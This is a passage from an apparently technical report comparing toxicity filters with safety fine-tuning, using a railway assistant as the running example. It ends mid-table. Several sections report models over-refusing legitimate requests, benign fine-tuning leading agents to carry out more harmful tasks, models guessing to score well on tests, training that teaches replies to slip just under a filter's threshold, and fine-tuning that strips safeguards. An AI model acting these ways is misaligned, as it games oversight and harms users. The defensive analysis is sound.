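All six openly available general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which Liu and colleagues had applied to guard models. The method divides the raw score by a temperature *T*, which for a yes-or-no verdict is the same as taking the *T*th root of the odds. For example, a 99% chance of harm is odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 6 reduces the odds to about 2.15 to 1, a 68% chance.

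Hu chose each model's temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

The correction did not change any verdicts, because the models flagged texts at 50% and the correction never moves a score across that line. At another threshold, verdicts can change. With a temperature of 6, a score of 2% becomes 34%, which crosses the 4.8% threshold for a service that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrong block. Developers should fit the temperature to their own traffic, since its share of harmful texts may differ from that in Hu's data, where it was about half.

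Temperature scaling also does not help decide which texts to send to a person, because it does not change their order of confidence. When Hu set aside the half of the texts that each model was least confident about, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. For Gemma-2-9B it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but for OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, even though OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors.

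The best model depends on how common harmful content is. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, OLMo's errors do the least harm of the six openly available models if no more than 5% of content is harmful, because it rarely flags harmless text. But the benchmark's rates are a poor guide to whether a filter is worth using, because Hu's harmless texts include many chosen to provoke false alarms. OLMo would probably flag a far smaller share of ordinary replies at the service with a million replies a day. If the benchmark's rates did apply there, and a miss were 20 times as bad as a wrong block, OLMo's errors would do as much harm each day as about 152,000 wrong blocks, compared with 100,000 for the 5,000 toxic replies if there were no filter.

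Small changes to the prompt can also affect a model's errors. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks, first having them answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to let it through, then swapping the letters. In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed whether the model mainly flagged harmless texts or mainly missed harmful ones. The railway should test a model with the exact prompt it will use, and retest it after any edit to the prompt.

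### When the classifier changes

A filter can also become less accurate even if the deployer changes nothing. Customers may start to use a new insult, or the railway may open a route to another country and receive messages in another language. The vendor may also replace the classifier, which is why OpenAI warns that rules based on its moderation scores may need recalibrating.

Perspective API's toxicity scores have changed substantially over time. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, whose makers had obtained the original scores before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in the meantime, and it told users that it could not announce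 every update.

Changes to a moderation API such as Perspective can make a language model look safer than it is. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pozzobon (2023) gives GPT-3 as an example. Researchers had it continue each toxic prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score for each prompt. These scores averaged 0.75 originally and 0.62 when Perspective rescored the same continuations. Anyone who compared a new model's current score with GPT-3's old one would have mistaken some of the change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

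The problem also affected HELM, a benchmark that was adding language models over time. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing output of all 37 models when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking, which runs from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd.

The benchmark of 14 guards takes most of its labels from the old scores, so they still influence current research. Perspective's threat scores changed more than its other scores between 2020 and 2023. The 14 guards also had their lowest average recall on threats, at 43%. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be texts that a later version of Perspective would not have rated as threats.

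An improvement to a moderation model can also make a deployer's thresholds out of date. When OpenAI introduced omni-moderation in 2024, it reported an improvement of 42% across its multilingual test, but 6.4-fold in Telugu and 5.6-fold in Bengali. A threshold chosen for the older model could have produced very different error rates in those languages after the switch, so a deployer should recheck each language after an update.

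### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API will stop working after December 31, 2026. According to its closure notice, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and Jigsaw wants to work on other challenges.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques of the tool, and the other 223 used it in these ways:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
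|---|---|
| A system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Measuring the toxicity of language models' output or testing their safety | 61 |
| Studying online conversations | 50 |
| Removing toxic text from training data | 29 |

Some researchers labelled training data with Perspective's scores, trained a classifier on those labels, and then tested the classifier against Perspective's scores as well. If Perspective wrongly rated a harmless sentence about gay people as toxic, a classifier that had learned the same mistake would score better for repeating it. Testing against human labels would have exposed the error.

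Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new tools with it. They advise using the archive only for historical comparison and prefer human labels for new tests. A deployer that still uses Perspective has until the end of December to score its own test set and save the results with the date and threshold, because it won't be able to get new scores after that.

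Discourse, which makes software for online forums, had a Perspective plugin. Its staff now recommend its AI plugin, which uses general-purpose language models to sort posts. A forum that switches cannot reuse its old threshold, because a language model's verdict is a different kind of result from a Perspective score of 0.7.

### Preparing for updates and closures

Developers can postpone some changes by fixing the version they use. OpenAI's *omni moderation latest* lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which stays the same, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only omni-moderation-latest, a name under which the model may change. The railway could use the dated version for its live filter and test any newer one before switching.

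Providers eventually retire even fixed versions of a moderation model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on April 28, 2025 the company gave six months' notice that it would shut down its older moderation models, including text-moderation-stable. They stopped working on October 27.

A fixed test set helps detect changes that the vendor does not announce. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The railway could do the same every week with 1,000 labelled replies. Since the texts stay the same, a clear shift in the scores would point to a change in the classifier. The set should include many replies with scores near the threshold, because a small shift can change their verdicts.

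The fixed set cannot reveal a change in the railway's traffic, such as a new insult, so the railway also needs to label fresh samples of flagged and unflagged replies from time to time. If precision falls on the fresh samples but scores on the fixed set stay the same, the traffic or the labelling has probably changed. Sampling error can also produce small differences, so the railway should compare the confidence intervals before changing a threshold.

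The application should log the date, the classifier's version, the policy, the threshold, the raw scores and the action taken for every check. The developers can use the raw scores to calculate how many past replies a different threshold would have flagged, without sending the replies to the service again. The logs may contain customers' personal data, so the railway has to restrict access and delete the logs when it no longer needs them.

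The railway should also choose a possible replacement before its vendor announces a closure. It can run the replacement on its labelled replies, set a threshold, and then log the replacement's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. Replies on which the two filters disagree are particularly useful to label, because one of the filters must be wrong about each. The railway still needs to label random samples of the rest, since both filters may miss the same insult.

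An open guard model that the railway runs on its own servers avoids the risk of a sudden shutdown, and its weights change only when the railway installs a new version. But the railway then needs money and staff to run it, and to retrain or replace it as customers' language changes.

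## How external filters compare with safety fine-tuning

An external filter screens a model's input or output, while safety fine-tuning changes the model so that it responds differently. If a railway's assistant tends to insult customers who complain, a filter can block the insults, but fine-tuning can teach the model to apologise and file the complaint instead.

### How safety fine-tuning works

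A base model has only learned to continue text, so it imitates its training data, including the abusive parts. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. For example, they might pair an angry message about a cancelled train with a calm reply about refunds.

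In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the main model's weights to favour the kind of answer preferred. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the training examples cover only a tiny part of what users might ask, and that models trained this way still often refuse legitimate requests.

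Safety training used to concentrate on when to refuse, which made models' refusals sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that asked more bluntly.

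OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called safe completions, which considers the request and also scores the answer. In the first stage, a reasoning model answers prompts that include the written safety policy, and a judge model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The trained model can answer in full, give only general information, or refuse with a reason and an alternative.

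In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a customer asks the railway's assistant for a message that will frighten a conductor who was rude to her. With invented scores, four possible answers might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening message | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
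| A message that calls the conductor an idiot | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal to threaten him, with an offer to file a complaint | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A filter could reject the first two answers but could not write the last one, because it can only accept or reject text. To get a new answer, the application has to ask a model for one. In a test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a streaming Qwen3Guard model made the main model go back and rewrite unsafe passages, which improved both the safety and the judged quality of the replies.

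OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one of which was trained to give safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gave a bare refusal 1 point and a useful alternative 3.

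Human reviewers also preferred safe-completion training to refusal training. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people compare the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe.

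Other developers are also training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this growing body of work.

### The 2020 and 2021 comparisons

Researchers compared filtering with training before chat assistants became common. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each of four ranges of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. GPT-2 then continued each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. The table shows how often at least one continuation had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more:

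| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| Steered decoding (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |

The word filter, which blocked GPT-2 from generating any word on C4's blocklist, helped little. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents worked much better, whereas training on toxic text raised the toxicity figure for non-toxic prompts to 77%.

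Steered decoding leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal state as it generates text. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) uses a small classifier to push that state away from toxic text. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations for each of 10,000 openings. A smaller sample is less likely to include a toxic continuation, which may partly explain why PPLM did better than further training.

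All these percentages look high because a batch of 25 continuations counts as toxic if even one of them is. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 outputs crossed the toxicity threshold. If each output independently had that chance of being toxic, about 66% of batches of 25 would contain at least one toxic output.

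We can learn little about classifiers from the 2020 results, because a word list is a weak filter. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a stronger filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. For each prompt, the filter used a toxicity classifier to score up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.

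The team compared this filter with a change in training. They removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.05 from C4, which left 22% of the documents, and trained the model again from scratch. The measure is the same as in the previous table:

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Steered decoding (PPLM) | 25% | 76% |
| Training on filtered text | 17% | 41% |
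| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Filtered training and output filter | 1% | 8% |

The output filter did better than removing toxic text before training, even though the training data had been selected with Perspective, which also scored the results. But the filter could use up to four continuations for each one it returned, so it combined filtering with regeneration. Removing toxic text before training also differs from today's safety fine-tuning. The comparison shows that a good output filter can greatly improve a model that has had no safety training.

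At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too. However, after the strongest interventions, people judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be acceptable. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

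### What the two methods do to text about minorities

Welbl and colleagues also measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less accurately. The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. But human raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity.

The increase was larger for text about female actors than male actors, and for text about minority ethnic groups than European Americans. It was also larger for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English, a pattern that *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had found with other methods. A model changed in this way may be worse at writing about these groups even when the text is friendly.

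The output filter raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. This looks fairer, but loss is a poor way to detect bias in an output filter. Suppose the model writes a certain text with probability *p*, and the filter accepts that text at least a fraction ε of the time. After filtering, the text's probability is at least ε*p*. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than

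−ln(ε) / *n*

If a filter accepted each 100-token text about female actors only once in 100 attempts, the loss would rise by at most 0.046. The filter could block nearly all such text and still appear harmless by this measure, so a deployer has to count how often it blocks acceptable text about each group.

### Toxicity since the early tests

Modern assistants have had much more training than GPT-2. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions:

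| Prompts | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Toxic | 98.75% | 62.79% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but they more likely show how often a prompt led to at least one toxic output. For toxic prompts, the base model's percentage is higher than its average maximum score of 0.84, and an average score cannot exceed the average maximum. Instruction tuning teaches more than safety, so safety training may not account for the whole improvement.

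An assistant that is polite to ordinary customers may still produce abuse when someone tries to provoke it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of implicit hate used in the 2025 audit of moderation APIs. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of the models' responses were toxic.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that including text from 4chan, an internet forum, in a model's training data helped the model form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made its toxicity easier to reduce afterwards. This suggests that developers who plan to fine-tune a model may do better to keep some toxic text in the original data rather than remove it all.

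A 2026 experiment isolated the effect of an output check, though on harmful requests in general, not toxicity alone. In one of their setups, Cognetti and Krishnamachari blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.9 or above and sent those below 0.3 straight to the model. For prompts in between, Jev also checked the model's reply:

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
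| Without the output check | 47 of 720 | 4 of 250 |
| With the output check | 40 of 720 | 10 of 250 |

The output check stopped 7 of the 36 replies to harmful prompts that it examined (19%) and 6 of 43 replies to harmless prompts (14%), including one about choking an opponent in judo. The test was hard because the input check had already removed the obvious cases and Jev received each reply without the question. The result therefore does not contradict the large gain from output filtering in 2021, when the filter checked everything an untrained model wrote.

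### What later fine-tuning does to safety training

The railway might fine-tune an open model on past conversations so that it learns to handle bookings. This can weaken the model's safety training even if the new examples contain nothing harmful.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers from two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They then gave each model 440 unsafe instructions, such as requests for insults or help with crimes. Every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than its original.

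Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, so the damage seems to come more from the new material than from fine-tuning itself.

The effect on toxicity was less uniform. When the Mistral model complied with requests for hate speech, its replies had higher average and maximum Perspective scores after fine-tuning on Dolly. The Llama model also complied more often, but the average toxicity of its replies changed less, and some were harmless. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) also found changes that were hard to predict, including in popular models that volunteers had fine-tuned to improve their use of other languages.

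Fine-tuning for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can have larger effects. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding. They then gave the coding agents harmful tasks and also tested two guard models on the fine-tuned agents:

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before and after | Refused, before and after | Refused with Llama Guard 3 | Refused with WildGuard |
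|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% | 11% | 33% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% | 38% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% | 12% | 27% |

The models may have completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning partly because they had become more skilled. In web browsing, Qwen2.5's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 3% to 13%, but it also completed four times as many of them, presumably because it had become better at using websites for any purpose. Greater skill is a less likely explanation for Llama 3.1's coding result, because its success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%.

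The fine-tuning seems to have changed how replies begin. Before it, every refusal by Llama 3.1 in the web test started with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probability to words that start carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced its replies to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. A longer opening sentence, chosen by an automatic search, restored many refusals and reduced success on ordinary tasks much less. This suggests that the model kept much of its ability to recognise harmful tasks after fine-tuning.

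The guard models were the same for every agent and let most harmful tasks through. Llama Guard 3 also received the same tasks each time, so the differences in its column presumably reflect the agents' own refusals. It added only about one percentage point for GPT-4o-mini.

The test may understate what the guards could do. They received only the first step of each task, except that WildGuard also received the agent's response. Llama Guard 3's instructions were to assess the agent's last message, which it did not receive, and none of the 13 categories in its policy mentions dangerous code. A filter that is unaffected by fine-tuning of the main model can still be unsuited to the model's new task.

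Even for ordinary conversation, the railway should retest its filter after fine-tuning the assistant, because the assistant's style may have changed. *Optimus* (2025) notes that toxicity classifiers generalise poorly to toxic language unlike their training data.

### Keeping safety training during fine-tuning

Developers can reduce the damage that further training does to a model's safety by mixing safety examples into the new data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found that when Llama 3 trained on school mathematics problems without such examples, its rate of harmful responses on one safety test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%.

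The original safety examples would be a natural choice to mix into the training data, but companies rarely release them, even with open models. So the team had each model write its own safety-related prompts and answers. A guard model identified unsafe answers, and the team replaced them with safe ones. These examples made up 10% of the training data.

The table shows the average rate of harmful responses over five kinds of fine-tuning and four safety tests:

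| Model | No safety examples | Model-written examples | Public BeaverTails examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 43.42% |

Adding safety data is not enough by itself. BeaverTails, a public collection of safety examples, made three of the four models much worse. The model-written examples helped all four and usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one percentage point. Exceptions included Mistral, whose accuracy on a pronoun test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. The railway could use this method if it controls the fine-tuning, but it would still have to test the result.

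### Who can remove each safeguard

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the external filter. Safety training changes the model's weights, so it still influences a downloaded copy run without the filter. In this respect, safety training protects better than a filter against uses that the developer does not supervise.

A determined user can also undo safety fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the refusal rate of Llama 2 chat models from 100% to about 1%. In another experiment they cite, 100 malicious examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards.

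A hosted model gives its vendor more control. Researchers have removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 harmful examples, but a vendor that offers fine-tuning can screen the examples and keep a filter on the output. Screening for harmful examples misses harmless data that weakens safety training, so the output filter is still useful.

The railway's customers can reach its assistant only through the railway's servers, so they cannot switch off the filter. A bypass is more likely to come from inside the company, for instance if another team builds a second application that calls the model directly. The railway can prevent this by sending every call through one gateway that applies the checks.

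### Training for caution and checking facts

Developers can also train a model to say when it does not know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models often guess instead. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The problem starts in the original training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. The team proved a link between writing false statements and failing to tell true ones from false ones:

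error rate ≥ 2*c* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *c* is the misclassification rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid statements and errors. *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that the team expects to be small after the original training. If the model's probabilities don't separate the right birthday from the wrong ones, *c* is high and the model must often write a wrong one.

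A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This applies to models that closely imitate their training data. A model can avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so.

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One admits that it does not know the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right:

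| | Admits uncertainty | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 640 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 360 |
| Score with no penalty | 600 | 640 |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | 600 | 280 |

Developers who want a high score on the usual tests have a reason to train models that guess. The team wants benchmark makers to change how their existing tests are scored, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

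A penalty for wrong answers can also set how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This rule has the same form as the earlier one for blocking toxic replies, and both depend on well-calibrated probabilities.

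Training for caution and checking answers against a source deal with different mistakes:

| Situation | Model trained for caution | Check against the current refund terms |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the refund deadline | It can say so | The check can catch a wrong guess |
| The model confidently remembers an old deadline | It will probably give the old deadline | The check can catch the error |
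| The customer asks when a nearby museum opens | It can say that it does not know | The terms contain nothing to check against |

A cautious model's reply is also more useful to the customer than a blocked answer, since it can show which part is uncertain. But an overly cautious model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no factual errors and be useless to the railway's customers.

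The railway could instead fine-tune the model on its refund terms, but every change to the terms would require more training. Fine-tuning on new information can also increase hallucinations, as it did after an initial reduction in a 2024 study cited by Kalai and colleagues. For a deadline that may change, it is safer to update one document and check each answer against it.

### Cost, auditing and control

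Most of the work in safety fine-tuning happens before the model goes into use. It adds no extra call for each request, although an explanation with alternatives takes more tokens than a bare refusal. The computing needed for training varies greatly. Fraser and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on a single A100 graphics processor, while Welbl and colleagues needed about five days on 128 processors to train each version of their model from scratch.

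An external filter adds processing time to every request, but the added time can be small. The output guard built by Lenin and colleagues takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply when it checks 64 replies at once on one H100 processor. For a 400-token reply, this comes to about 0.15 seconds, spread over the time the model takes to write it.

A filter is also easier to audit on its own than a model's safety training, because its operator only has to run it on labelled replies. To audit safety training, testers have to generate answers and then judge them, and chance affects the result. Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of the same Llama model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe instructions the versions followed ranged from 73% to 82%, so a single test of one version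 could mislead testers about the training method.

Developers can also train a model for the particular filter it will face, as Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose, but the table compares the two methods separately:

| | External filter | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The deployer can change rules, thresholds and written policies. Only the vendor can retrain a hosted classifier. | The vendor, or a deployer with an open model or access to a fine-tuning service |
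| How fast | Minutes for a word or threshold, longer for a new classifier. Every change needs testing. | As long as it takes to prepare examples, train the model and test it again |
| Cost per request | Almost nothing for a word list, up to one or more model calls for other checks | No additional call, but possibly longer answers |
| What it can see | Only the text the deployer sends it, which can include a source the main model never received | The conversation, instructions and documents in the model's context |
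| How it fails | It misses bad text, blocks good text or stops working in an outage. Someone who controls the application can leave it out. | The model gives unsafe answers to unusual prompts or refuses harmless ones. Later fine-tuning can weaken the training. |
| How to audit it | Run labelled texts through it and read its logs | Generate several answers to each test prompt, judge them, and repeat after every round of training |

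## Combining filters with a safety-trained model

The service that sends 1,000,000 replies a day, 0.5% of them toxic, could use both safety training and a filter. Suppose training cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, or 2,000 replies a day. If the filter catches 90% of those, 200 toxic replies reach customers each day.

But the 90% may come from a test full of open insults, which safety training has probably removed from the model's replies. If most of the remaining 2,000 replies are veiled remarks and the filter catches only 40% of the 2,000, then 1,200 reach customers, or 0.12% of all replies.

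The developers should therefore test the filter on the errors the trained model still makes. They can log how the filter classifies the model's replies and have people label a sample. If 0.2% of replies are toxic, they would have to label about 50,000 random replies to find 100 toxic ones, so stratified sampling is even more useful here.

Training also lowers the filter's precision. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would flag 9,980 acceptable replies a day and 800 toxic ones. About 7% of the flagged replies would be toxic, compared with 31% before training.

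### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this holds only if the layers fail independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the general case. It was written for software flaws, but it also fits toxic replies:

share that escapes = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

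Here *b* is the chance that the model gives a toxic reply to a given message, and *t* is the chance that the filter would miss such a reply. E is the average over all messages. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the messages that most often provoke toxic replies also tend to be those whose toxic replies the filter misses. In the example, multiplication gives 0.2% × 10% = 0.02%, and the covariance adds the other 0.10 percentage points.

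Ghanem also suggests a simple test in which developers divide the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the example, the ratio is 60% / 10% = 6.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although later work found that such redundancy can still be worthwhile. One explanation for the shared failures is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

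Safety-trained models and guard models seem to overlap in a similar way. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites a study by Karne that compared requests a model had refused with requests it had answered. Guards and internal monitors flagged the refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which triggers both the refusal and the flag. Many of the requests an input filter flags may therefore be ones the model would have refused anyway.

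Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 regular expressions, and the others were language models acting as judges:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
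|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but adding a second judge helped much less than expected from its own accuracy. Using judges from different vendors made little difference. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in the judges' errors came from cases that are hard for any judge. The study also did not test the checks against people trying to evade them.

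A check can fail independently of a safety-trained model and still be a poor check. On cloud computing and similar tasks that the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. A word list might likewise be independent of the model but catch hardly any veiled insults.

A more accurate check may also catch nothing that the other safeguards miss. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The railway should therefore compare possible filters on the replies that its existing safeguards miss, rather than by overall score.

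One judge in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. For the railway, referring a reply to staff counts as a catch only if they read it before the customer does.

Different models also often make the same factual errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer. The railway would therefore do better to check a refund deadline against its terms than to ask a second model whether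 it sounds right.

The reductions in toxicity from a filter and from training sometimes multiply. Welbl and colleagues combined an output filter with a model trained on text from which they had removed toxic documents. They reported results for batches of 25 continuations, which can be converted to rough rates for single continuations by assuming that every continuation is equally likely to be toxic. On toxic openings, the rate was about 7.8% with neither method, 2.1% with the training, 1.5% with the filter and 0.33% with both. If the two reductions multiplied exactly, the rate with both would be 0.39%. This comparison is only rough, because Perspective scored the results and the filter could choose among four drafts.

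### Training against the filter's threshold

Suppose that before training, the filter had caught 90% of the service's own 5,000 toxic replies and missed 500. If training only removed toxic replies, the number missed could not rise to 1,200. The increase would mean that training had turned some open insults into veiled ones.

This could happen if developers rewarded the model for getting past the filter. For example, the model might replace "Only an idiot would miss that deadline" with "Most people manage to read a deadline" because the second version scores 0.45 and the filter blocks at 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the general problem a form of Goodhart's law, under which a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

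Ball and Haupt argue that such training pushes replies towards the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Let *t* be the filter's score, with higher scores meaning less safe, and let τ be the threshold. Let U₀(*t*) be the value to the whole system of sending a reply with that score, and U₁(*t*) the value of blocking it. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- U₀ never rises as the score rises.
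- U₁ never falls as the score rises.
- The threshold is set where sending and blocking are equally good, so U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

The system takes the better action at each score, so its value is U(*t*) = max{U₀(*t*), U₁(*t*)}. By the theorem, U is lowest at the threshold τ. At scores below τ, sending is worth at least as much as it is at τ, and the same is true of blocking at scores above τ.

The earlier error costs illustrate this. If a miss costs 20 and a wrong block costs 1, the threshold is a 1/21 chance that the reply is toxic:

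| Chance that the reply is toxic | Better action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send | 0.20 |
| 4.8% (the threshold) | Either | 0.95 |
| 50% | Block | 0.50 |
| 90% | Block | 0.10 |

Ball and Haupt therefore reward the model for staying away from the threshold:

reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

A separate reward model supplies *u*, a score for how useful the reply is. The second term is 0.05 for a reply that the filter scores at 0.45, and 0.45 for one that it scores at 0.05. The second term is also 0.45 for a reply that scores 0.95, because the filter can easily block it.

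They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them attempts to get around safety training, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged what the filtered system would show a user, before and after the training:

| Model | Harm score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | +0.13 |
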